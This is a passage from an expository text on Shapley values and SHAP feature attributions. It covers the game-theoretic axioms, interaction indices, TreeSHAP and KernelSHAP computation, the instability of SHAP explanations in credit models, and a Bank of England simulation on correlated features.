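| Symmetry | Players with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same share | Add the men in a fixed order and pay each man what he adds | $5, $0, $0 |
| Null player | A player who never changes the value gets nothing | Split the total equally | $1.67 each |
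| Additivity | If a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of his shares in those games | Split the total equally among everyone except null players | $2.50, $2.50, $0 |

Additivity is the least obvious of the four. Suppose one game pays $4 for the first man's presence alone, and another pays $2 for the second man's presence alone. The rule in the last row gives them $4 and $2 if they play the games separately, but $3 each if the games are combined into one. When a model adds up the outputs of many small models, additivity lets an analyst explain each small model separately and add the contributions.

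Shapley's original list had only three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives a version in which the efficiency axiom also covers null players. If a group contains everyone who ever makes a difference, its members must divide the group's whole value among themselves. Applying this to all the players gives ordinary efficiency, and applying it to everyone except a null player shows that the null player gets nothing.

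We can see why only one rule satisfies the axioms by breaking a game into simple pieces. Each piece belongs to one coalition and adds a fixed amount to the total when all members of that coalition are present. The sickness score has three pieces: 5 for the fever, 5 for the cough and −8 for having both. A patient with both symptoms therefore scores 5 + 5 − 8 = 2.

In a single piece, the members of the coalition are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so symmetry and efficiency require the members to split the amount equally. Additivity requires each player's total share to be the sum of that player's shares in the pieces. The fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1, as before. Any game can be split into pieces like these, and the axioms determine the shares in every piece, so no other rule can satisfy the axioms.

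### Replacing additivity with monotonicity

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced the null player and additivity axioms with a condition called strong monotonicity. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another with the same players, his share must also be at least as large in that game. Young showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition, efficiency and symmetry. Lundberg and Lee cite the version he published in a journal in 1985.

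The proof first uses monotonicity to show that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same share in both, since neither share can be smaller than the other. In the sickness game, the piece that adds 5 to the score for the cough adds the same amount with or without the fever. Removing this piece therefore changes neither the fever's marginal contributions nor its share.

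The remaining game has two pieces, 5 for the fever and −8 for having both symptoms, which total −3. The cough's share of this game doesn't depend on the fever's piece, so we can find it by removing that piece too. That leaves only the −8, which symmetry and efficiency split equally between the symptoms. The cough's share of the two-piece game is therefore −4, and efficiency gives the fever the rest, −3 − (−4) = 1. The fever's share of the original game must also be 1.

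The general argument works the same way, by induction on the number of pieces. A game with no pieces gives every coalition a value of 0, so everyone gets 0. In a larger game, if a player is outside the coalition of some piece, removing that piece gives a smaller game in which that player's share is already known. The players who belong to every piece are interchangeable, so they split what is left equally. Young's own proof is longer because he considers only games in which two separate groups never lose by merging, a condition that the sickness score doesn't meet.

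Young points out that his proof uses only part of the monotonicity condition, namely that a player's share depends only on that player's marginal contributions. Additivity then follows from the other conditions.

### From dividing money to explaining predictions

Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 proposed using the Shapley value to measure the importance of each feature in a linear regression, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). The value of a coalition of features was the R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for) of a regression on only those features. This method divided a model's overall fit among its features and did not explain individual predictions.

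Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions. They filled in the absent features with values from the training data, so they didn't have to train a new model for every coalition. Datta, Sen and Zick did almost the same in 2016 in a framework called Quantitative Input Influence. They treated filling in a feature as an intervention that breaks its correlation with the others. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee brought these methods together with LIME and two methods that pass a neural network's output back through its layers, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

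Their Theorem 1 shows that, for a given value function, the Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency is Young's monotonicity for models: if a model changes so that a feature's effect stays the same or grows in every coalition, the feature's contribution must not fall.

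Most of the mathematics came from Young. Lundberg and Lee observed that it also applies to methods designed without game theory in mind. Any such method whose contributions differ from the Shapley values must break local accuracy or consistency. LIME can do this because its inventors chose its regression weights by rule of thumb.

The theorem as printed needs two corrections. Symmetry is needed to exclude fixed orders of adding features, although Lundberg and Lee call it redundant. For example, adding the fever first and the cough second gives contributions of 5 and −3, which have all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to drop symmetry deliberately and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The weights in the theorem's formula are also wrong, because they belong to coalitions without feature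 i while the sum uses coalitions with it. Lundberg and Lee give the correct formula earlier in their paper.

The theorem's main limitation is that it takes the value function as given. The sickness example treats an absent symptom as one that the patient doesn't have. SHAP treats it as one that we don't know about, and uses the model's expected output given the known features. Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other. The expected score is then 3 if we know nothing, 3.5 if we know about one symptom and 2 if we know about both:

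| Meaning of "absent" | Neither present | One present | Both present | Contribution of each symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient doesn't have it | 0 | 5 | 2 | +1 |
| We don't know whether she has it | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

Both rows use the same model and patient, and both pairs of contributions satisfy Theorem 1, but the two pairs have opposite signs. The patient's symptoms raise her score relative to a healthy person's and lower it relative to the average patient's. When features are correlated, we must also choose how to calculate the expectation.

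The theorem also takes the list of features as given. Suppose the data contain the fever twice under different names, and knowing either entry means knowing both. The cough in the original example then contributes +5 if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and −3 otherwise. Its average falls from +1 to −⅓, although nothing about the patient has changed. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect generally for a value function based on what the known features reveal about the others.

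### A survey of people's answers

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the Shapley value matches human intuition. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Thirty people divided the sickness score between the symptoms, and 52 divided the $5 among the men. The most common answers they reported for each task agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

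The most common answer can still be a minority view. If 12 of the 30 people gave it, the share in a larger population could plausibly be between about 25% and 58%. The sickness question is also too easy, because anyone who splits 2 equally between two interchangeable symptoms arrives at the Shapley values without thinking about orders.

The question about money is a better test. An equal split between the two successful men would give them $2.50 each, and a split in proportion to their scores would give them about $2.78 and $2.22. But the proportional shares, rounded to whole dollars, are $3 and $2, the same as the Shapley values, so an answer of $3 and $2 doesn't show that people reasoned as Shapley did.

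The survey suggests that Shapley's division seems reasonable to many people in simple cases. It doesn't test whether the contributions would help anyone understand a model, because the participants already knew exactly how the scores and the money worked.

### Interactions

A model that adds one point for each symptom would also have contributions of +1 and +1. In that model, curing the patient's fever would lower her score from 2 to 1, while in the sickness model it would raise her score from 2 to 5. A doctor who saw only the contributions couldn't tell which model they came from.

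They can't tell the models apart because the Shapley value hides the interaction between the symptoms, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

v(both) − v(fever) − v(cough) + v(neither) = 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8

Each symptom adds 5 on its own, and the Shapley value then charges each of them half of the −8. An interaction index reports such joint effects separately. With more than two features, the interaction between features i and j can depend on the coalition T that they join:

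Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

An index therefore needs a way to average Δᵢⱼ(T) over the coalitions, and a rule for what the single features get.

The Shapley interaction index averages over random orders in which the pair joins as if it were one player, while single features keep their ordinary Shapley values. For the patient, it gives 1 to each symptom and −8 to the pair. These values add up to −6 instead of 2, so they don't split the score.

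*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposed an index whose values do add up to the prediction. The user chooses the size of the largest group of features to report. If that size is two, each single feature gets its effect when nothing else is present, and each pair gets its average interaction with the features that come before both of its members in a random order. For the patient, this gives 5 for each symptom and −8 for the pair, which add up to 2. Interactions among three or more features are included in the numbers for the pairs.

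Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, approximate each coalition's value by adding up numbers assigned to the single features and pairs in it. They choose the numbers that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions, while requiring the sums for the empty and full coalitions to be exact. If they allow only single features, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. With pairs, the patient's numbers are again 5, 5 and −8.

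The indices disagree more when there are more players. Tsai and colleagues give an example with 11 workers. A worker alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, because some pairs don't cooperate. All 11 workers together produce 11 − 5.5 = 5.5.

| Index | Each worker | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
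| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 |

Once two other workers are present, the interaction between any further pair is exactly −0.1, so Faith-Shap seems to describe this team best. Shapley-Taylor correctly credits a lone worker with nothing, but it then has to attribute the whole output to pairs, so workers appear to help each other when they mostly get in each other's way. Faith-Shap reflects this interference but wrongly credits a lone worker with 0.95.

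Tsai and colleagues explain that the natural extensions of Shapley's axioms to groups of features allow many different indices, so the answer is no longer unique. The inventors of each index added a requirement to single theirs out. Shapley-Taylor requires that an interaction among several features not count towards smaller groups, except groups of the largest size reported. Faith-Shap requires the best fit to all the coalitions.

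The Python package shapiq, which Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) introduced in *shapiq*, can compute all three indices. Its PyPI page lists version 1.8.0 from October 2026. In an example there, the package explains a prediction of Californian house prices from eight features. Including all groups of up to four features produces 162 numbers instead of eight. Researchers are still working on faster estimation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), for example, derives closed formulas for two kinds of index.

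The developers also report that, before August 2026, one of the package's methods for tree models sometimes assigned contributions to the wrong features without a warning. Checking completeness would not have revealed this error, because swapping contributions between features does not change their total.

### Fair shares and useful explanations

Kumar and colleagues argue that an allocation can be suitable for dividing a payoff and still be a poor explanation. A group that earns $5 has to pay out exactly $5, and its members may want a fair split. Neither reason applies to a prediction, because it doesn't have to be distributed and features have no interests to protect.

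Among other things, Kumar and colleagues criticize the additivity axiom. They quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, which calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" because the sum of two games often has no useful meaning. But without additivity, the axioms would also allow the rule that splits the total equally among all features except null players, which would be uninformative even for a linear model. Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for some models that aren't sums.

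Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and have mean zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. For inputs of 10, 0.1 and 1, the output is 1 and each contribution is ⅓. An equal split is defensible as a division of credit, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to change the prediction. Raising the first feature by 1 would raise the output by 0.1, while raising the second by 1 would raise it by 10.

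They also object to averaging over all coalitions, because people who ask for an explanation usually want one relevant comparison. In their example, a beetle with either of two mutations grows long wings at certain temperatures. If a beetle has both, neither mutation was necessary for its long wings, but the temperature was, so people prefer the temperature as an explanation. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with splitting the outcome among all three causes.

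They don't specify a value function for the beetle, however. If the value is 1 when the present factors are enough for long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets ⅔ and each mutation gets ⅙. The Shapley value gives the largest share to the necessary cause here, but it doesn't show that it was necessary, and a different set of causes could produce the same shares.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes the related objection that some coalitions should not count when measuring a feature's importance. Including them can give a relevant feature a contribution of zero or an irrelevant feature a nonzero one.

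Defenders of the Shapley value can answer the objection about additivity with Young's theorem, which doesn't assume it. His monotonicity condition also makes sense for models, since it would be strange for a feature's contribution to fall when its effect had grown in every coalition. For those who prefer the original axioms, *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that they need to hold only for the game in question, the smaller games within it, and the sums and differences of these, so there is no need to add unrelated games.

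These results show that the formula doesn't depend on one questionable axiom, but they don't show that a person who asks for an explanation wants the prediction divided up. Tsai and colleagues' approximation argument addresses this better because it doesn't rely on fairness. On this view, the Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive model that best fits the value function, and they are meant to describe how the model being explained behaves.

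Even the best additive model can be unfaithful, since here it predicts a score of 1 for each symptom alone instead of 5. The argument also depends on how much weight the fit gives to each coalition. The Shapley value comes from a fit that gives the smallest and largest coalitions the most weight each and must match the empty and full ones exactly. Weighting all coalitions equally gives the Banzhaf value instead, which doesn't always satisfy completeness. Tsai and colleagues choose between such weightings using the axioms, including completeness, so their argument still requires the contributions to add up to the prediction.

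## A risk model made of decision trees: computing SHAP values

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The sickness score has two features and therefore four coalitions, but a model with 20 features has 1,048,576. If the value function fills in absent features from 100 background rows, explaining one prediction from the larger model takes over 100 million model runs.

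*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 algorithms for calculating Shapley values. The algorithms that sample the coalitions can explain any model, but their results vary randomly. Using a shortcut specific to one kind of model is much faster.

### The mortality model

The best-known shortcut is for models made of decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020) tried it on several medical datasets in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. One dataset came from NHANES I, a US health survey of the early 1970s that followed people for about 20 years. The preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), describes the NHANES I data as covering 14,407 people, with 79 features and 4,785 deaths.

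A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether someone's blood pressure is above 140, that leads to a number called a leaf. The mortality model adds up the leaves that a person reaches in 6,765 trees, after at most four questions in each. The trees are "boosted", which means the training procedure adds them one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees predicted deaths more accurately than a linear model or a neural network.

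The attributions showed several patterns that a ranking of features would not. High systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. The gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at about age 60, which fits other evidence that cardiovascular disease kills more men than women around that age. Many medical measurements had little effect on the predicted risk for most people but raised it greatly for a few. Hardly any lowered it greatly, so the model linked many unusual measurements to an early death and few to a long life.

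Some of this lopsidedness comes from the baseline. Suppose 2% of people have an abnormal test result that adds 1 to a model's output, regardless of the other features. The feature adds 0.02 on average, so its contribution is +0.98 for people with the abnormal result and −0.02 for everyone else. A rare protective result would produce the opposite pattern, but the model had few of those.

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) criticizes an illustration from this work in which a mortality rate of 4 is the sum 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. It argues that the model is still a black box to someone who sees only these numbers, because they don't know why they should accept the numbers, what the numbers mean medically or why adding them makes sense. The definition of the Shapley value explains why they can be added, since each is an average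 change in the model's expected output, but not what they mean medically. Interpreting the numbers also requires knowing their units. In *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*, a later study by the same group, the contributions add up to log-odds, so a contribution of 0.7 doubles the odds of death.

With 79 features, there are about 6 × 10²³ coalitions. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need 19 million years to explain one person's prediction.

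### Sampling the orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so we can estimate it from a random sample of orders. To explain a patient's prediction, we draw a random person from the background sample and a random order of the features. We start with that person's values and replace them one at a time with the patient's, in that order, running the model after each replacement. Each change in the output counts towards the feature just replaced. We repeat this with new people and orders, and average the changes for each feature.

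For the mortality model, one order takes 80 runs and gives one estimate for every feature, so 1,000 orders take 80,000 runs. The changes in each order add up to the difference between the two people's predictions. The averages therefore satisfy completeness exactly, if the base value is the average prediction for the people we drew. So we can't use completeness to check whether we have sampled enough orders.

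The error shrinks slowly. In the sickness example, the fever contributes +5 in half the orders and −3 in the other half, so an estimate from a single order is off from the true value of +1 by 4. With 100 random orders, the typical error is 4/√100 = 0.4, and reducing it to 0.04 takes 10,000 orders.

We can reduce the error by also running each order backwards. Within every pair of features, each feature then comes before the other once, which cancels any error from interactions between two features. For the sickness score, one order and its reverse give exactly +1. Interactions among three or more features can still cause errors.

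### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction for an input by fitting a linear regression to the model's behaviour near that input. It first switches off random groups of features, by deleting words from a text or replacing patches of a picture with the average of their neighbours. It runs the model on each altered input and gives more weight to inputs closer to the original. Then it fits the additive explanation model g, with one switch for each group, to the weighted results. The coefficients of g are the attributions, and a penalty usually keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small.

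The choice of weights can reverse the sign of the attributions. Suppose we explain the patient with both symptoms, giving her own case a weight of 1, each case with one symptom a weight of ½, and the case with neither a weight of ¼. The best-fitting line without a penalty has a coefficient of −⅓ for each symptom, whereas the Shapley values for the same four scores are +1 and +1. The line also predicts a score of 2.89 for the patient instead of 2. These weights are invented, but LIME's also fall as more features are switched off.

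Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this regression return the Shapley values. The penalty has to go, and a coalition S of the n features needs the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. They called this formula the Shapley kernel and the method KernelSHAP. With four features, the weights are:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
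|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 |

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which gives them infinite weight. In practice, the line must match both exactly, which guarantees completeness. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives a coalition with one feature as much weight as a coalition with all but one. These coalitions show what a single feature does when the others are all absent or all present.

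For the sickness score, the line must give 0 with no symptoms and 2 with both, so φ_fever + φ_cough = 2. Each symptom on its own scores 5 and has a weight of ½. The method therefore minimizes

½(5 − φ_fever)² + ½(5 − φ_cough)²

subject to that constraint, and the answer is 1 for each symptom.

Using every coalition would be as slow as the original formula, so KernelSHAP normally fits the regression to a sample of them. Each sampled coalition helps to estimate all the contributions. Lundberg and Lee contrast this with the older sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which estimated each feature's contribution separately.

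"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" compared KernelSHAP, Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its features, and the other used only 3 of 100. For one input to each tree, the paper estimated one feature's contribution 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range of the estimates. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling to reach the same accuracy, while LIME's values could differ substantially from the Shapley values.

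This is a narrow test, with one input per tree. The version of KernelSHAP in the test also included a lasso, a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, which suits a tree that ignores 97 features. LIME wasn't designed to estimate Shapley values, so its result counts less against it.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, the shortcut for trees, gives exact Shapley values without sampling. Because Shapley values are additive, it can handle one tree at a time. It relies on each leaf depending only on the features the tree splits on along the path to that leaf. In the mortality model, each path uses at most four of the 79 features.

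The value function follows the tree from the top. If a question concerns a feature that is present, it takes the branch that fits the patient. If the feature is absent, it takes both branches and weights them by the shares of the training data that went each way. For one leaf with the number c, TreeSHAP works as follows:

1. For each feature on the path to the leaf, it records two factors. The factor a is 1 if the patient's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. The factor b is the share of the training data that went towards the leaf at that feature's questions.
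2. The leaf adds c times a product to the value of a coalition. The product contains a for every feature on the path that is present and b for every one that is absent.
3. When feature i joins the coalition, its factor changes from b to a. Its marginal contribution is therefore c(aᵢ − bᵢ) times the product of the other features' factors.
4. The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so TreeSHAP doesn't need each product separately, only the sum of the products for each size. It gets these sums by multiplying out (b₁ + a₁t)(b₂ + a₂t)… for the other features. The number in front of tᵏ is the sum for coalitions of size k.
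5. It multiplies each sum by the Shapley weight for that size and adds up the results, then repeats this for every leaf and every tree.

With four features on the path, there are eight coalitions of the other three but only four coalition sizes. The saving grows quickly with depth, because each added feature doubles the number of coalitions but adds only one size. TreeSHAP also updates the sums as it moves down the tree, so leaves whose paths overlap share some of the computation.

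Applying the Shapley formula directly to T trees with up to L leaves each takes on the order of T × L × 2ⁿ steps for n features. TreeSHAP takes on the order of T × L × D² steps, where D is the greatest depth, so the number of features affects the number of steps only through the depth of the trees. The mortality model's trees have at most 16 leaves and a depth of 4, so TreeSHAP reduces the number of steps from about 6.5 × 10²⁸ to 1.7 million.

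Step 1 uses shares to fill in absent features. Another version of TreeSHAP uses background rows instead, and the two versions can give different SHAP values when features are correlated.

### Consistency in two small trees

An older method, by Saabas, is even faster. It follows the patient's path from the top of the tree and, at each question, credits the feature tested with the resulting change in the average output. These changes also add up to the prediction, but they can violate consistency, which means that a feature's contribution may fall even though its effect has grown.

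Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently. Tree A splits on fever first, then on cough. It returns 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so its average output is 20. To explain the output for a patient with both, TreeSHAP needs only the leaf with 80, since the others are 0. Each symptom has a = 1 and b = ½. The fever's marginal contribution is 80 × (1 − ½) = 40 if the cough is in the coalition and half of that if it is not. Both cases have a Shapley weight of ½, so the fever's SHAP value is 30, and so is the cough's.

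Tree B splits on cough first and adds 10 to the score of anyone who has one. It returns 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise, with an average of 25. The leaf with 90 contributes 33.75 to each symptom's SHAP value. The leaf with 10 is for patients with a cough but no fever, so the patient's fever keeps them from reaching it. This leaf contributes −3.75 to the fever's value and +1.25 to the cough's, for totals of 30 and 35.

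| Method | Tree | Base value | Fever | Cough | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | A | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| | B | 25 | 30 | 35 | 90 |
| Following the path | A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| | B | 25 | 40 | 25 | 90 |

Tree B relies on the cough more than tree A does. If we know nothing else, learning about the cough raises the expected output by 25 in tree B and 20 in tree A. If we already know about the fever, it raises the expected output by 45 in tree B and 40 in tree A. The cough's Shapley value is therefore 5 higher in tree B. But if we calculate contributions by following the path, the cough's contribution is only 25 in tree B, compared with 40 in tree A.

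This happens because following the path uses only the order of the questions in the tree, and both trees have an interaction that adds to the contribution of whichever symptom comes second. If we rearranged tree A to put the cough question first, its predictions would stay the same, but the cough's contribution would fall from 40 to 20. Averaging over thousands of trees doesn't necessarily remove this problem, because training tends to put the most useful questions near the top. Lundberg and colleagues therefore recommend TreeSHAP, even though following the path is faster.

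### Neural networks

Deep SHAP, another method from Lundberg and Lee, is for neural networks, which have no leaves to go through one by one. It divides the network into simple parts, finds the Shapley values for each part and combines them backwards from the output. For each part, it calculates a multiplier, the input's contribution divided by the difference between the input and its average. It then multiplies these multipliers along each route through the network, much as the chain rule in calculus multiplies rates of change.

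For example, suppose a network doubles x and then replaces any negative result with zero. If x is 2 and the reference value is −1, the inputs differ by 3 and the doubled values, 4 and −2, differ by 6, so the first multiplier is 6/3 = 2. The outputs, 4 and 0, differ by 4, so the second multiplier is 4/6. Multiplying both by the difference in x gives 2 × 4/6 × 3 = 4, the whole change in the output. When several inputs interact, Deep SHAP is only an approximation because it combines the parts as if they were linear.

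There is probably no fast way to compute exact SHAP values for every neural network, though particular networks may still be easy to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues, among others, proved that the problem is #P-hard for neural networks, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A logic puzzle with n yes-or-no unknowns can be turned into a network that outputs 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. The network's average output over all 2ⁿ inputs is then the share of inputs that solve the puzzle. By completeness, this average equals the prediction minus the sum of the contributions, so anyone who could compute the contributions quickly could also count the solutions quickly. Few computer scientists think this is possible for every puzzle.

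Researchers have therefore continued to improve the estimators. In 2025, Musco and Witter introduced leverage-score sampling, which changes how often KernelSHAP draws coalitions of each size. With ten features, the Shapley kernel gives one-feature coalitions almost three times the total weight of five-feature coalitions. Musco and Witter instead sample coalitions according to how strongly they could influence the regression, which makes every size equally likely.

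Regression-adjusted sampling, from Witter, Liu and Musco in the same year, first fits a simpler model to the values of the sampled coalitions. If this model consists of trees, as in the TreeMSR version, its exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Sampling is then needed only to correct for the difference between the simpler model and the real value function, so better-fitting trees leave less random error.

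Such methods are hard to judge on neural networks because the correct SHAP values are usually unknown. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating lower and upper bounds on a SHAP value. The method starts with all the coalitions that a feature could join and calculates the smallest and largest change that the feature could cause in any of them. It then splits the coalitions into those that include a second feature and those that don't, and calculates narrower bounds for each group. It keeps splitting the groups until the bounds are close enough or meet.

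In the sickness example, the first limits for the fever are −3 and +5. If we divide the coalitions by whether they include the cough, the fever's contribution is exactly −3 in one group and +5 in the other. Each group has half of the Shapley weight, so both limits become the average, +1.

The method finds the limits for a group by passing ranges of possible values through the layers, which avoids running the network on every coalition. If a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, then 2a − b must be between −1 and 2, and replacing negative values with zero leaves a range from 0 to 2. Boetius and colleagues mostly use a version that gives tighter limits by passing linear functions instead of ranges. If the network is linear within a group, this version gives the exact answer for the group at once.

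The researchers compared Verified SHAP with the method in the SHAP software that tries every coalition, using ten inputs from each dataset. The SHAP software's method was faster up to about a million coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions, about 34 million, in a median of 316 seconds. For a sonar dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to get every value to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't reach 1% within ten minutes. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no useful limits on the values.

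The structure of the network matters as much as the number of features. In one test, Boetius and colleagues divided a picture of a handwritten digit into 64 squares, which have more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. They still got exact values in 34 seconds because the value function was constant over large groups of coalitions.

They also used the exact values to test the estimators 100 times on each of three datasets. Leverage-score sampling had a lower mean squared error than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR's results varied greatly between datasets, although it had done well in earlier tests on models made of trees. Leverage-score sampling therefore looks like the safer choice for a neural network, though the tests covered only three datasets. All these estimators are much quicker than Verified SHAP for a single estimate, so the exact method is most useful for checking them.

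### Repeated runs on one prediction

SHAP estimates can be accurate on average and still give the same applicant different explanations on different runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They trained five kinds of model on four datasets (two on credit, one on diabetes and one on income). For each test case, they kept the model fixed and computed the SHAP values five times, using a new sample of 100 background rows each time. They used KernelSHAP and a method that samples feature orders, but not TreeSHAP.

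The results for KernelSHAP and one neural network, FT-Transformer, show how much the disagreement depends on the data:

| Dataset | Test cases | Cases where the five runs disagreed on the top feature | Pairs of runs that disagreed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so KernelSHAP could use all 1,024 coalitions, and the disagreement between runs there must come mainly from the background rows. Larger background samples reduce this disagreement. Two runs gave different sets of top three features 49% of the time with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600. But even with 100 rows, explaining the predictions for the 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

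Most of the changes in the contributions themselves were small. Features often have similar contributions, so a small change can reorder them. This may not mislead someone who looks at all the numbers, but a lender who uses the ranking to choose the main reasons for a refusal could give an applicant different reasons after each run.

One applicant in the German Credit data shows how far this can go. The model predicted with 94% probability that the applicant was a bad credit risk, and these are some of the contributions from the five runs:

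| Feature | Median | Lowest | Highest | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 1–4 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.065 | 1–5 |
| Amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 3–11 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 2–5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 2–11 |

In one run, the top three features were the amount of credit, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history, so the two lists shared no features. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

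Choosing the background rows more carefully has mixed results. Hwang and colleagues tried a method called "compress then explain", which selects rows that together resemble the whole training set. It reduced the share of run pairs that disagreed on the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but increased it slightly on the two smaller datasets.

Another common approach replaces the background rows with the centres of clusters of similar rows. This made the results much more consistent between runs, but they often differed from those calculated with all the training data. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed substantially in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly chosen rows. Fixing the random seed similarly makes one sample's result repeatable without making it more accurate.

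Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of SHAP values over several runs instead of a single set. For a model made of trees, TreeSHAP is a better solution if the shares stored in the trees are an acceptable way to fill in absent features, because it then needs no sampling and always gives the same answer for the same model. But retraining the model can also change the explanation. On the two smaller datasets, retraining with a different seed generally changed the SHAP values more than drawing new background rows did. More exact computation can't remove this variation, because the retrained models use the features differently.

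## Correlated inputs: a simulation by Bank of England staff

Correlated features carry much of the same information, so a model can often replace one with another. Retraining can therefore change how a model uses them. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how correlation affects explanations. The views in the post are theirs and not necessarily the Bank's.

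Cickovic and Serafino generated two kinds of dataset, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one kind and correlated in the other. In the correlated kind, the median absolute correlation between two features was about 0.20 and a few pairs had much stronger correlations, a pattern they consider typical of credit-risk data. In both kinds, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew every feature's true weight.

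They trained a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset, and explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking of the true weights, and repeated the whole process 500 times.

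They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In a list of ten features, swapping the first and fifth lowers it from 1 to 0.81, and swapping the first and last lowers it to 0.02.

Agreement for the top ten features was close to 1 when the features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest weights fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight rose into the top ten.

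Cickovic and Serafino blame the assumption, shared by all four methods, that features are independent. SHAP makes this assumption when its value function fills in absent features.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Let x_S be the known values of a coalition S, and let X_R be the values of the remaining features, which vary from person to person. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

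where E means the average over the background data. It keeps the known values and takes the others from randomly chosen rows, whether or not those rows resemble the person whose prediction we want to explain. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The condition after the bar restricts the average to rows that match the known values. If the features are independent, matching doesn't change the average, so both functions give the same Shapley values. Some researchers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

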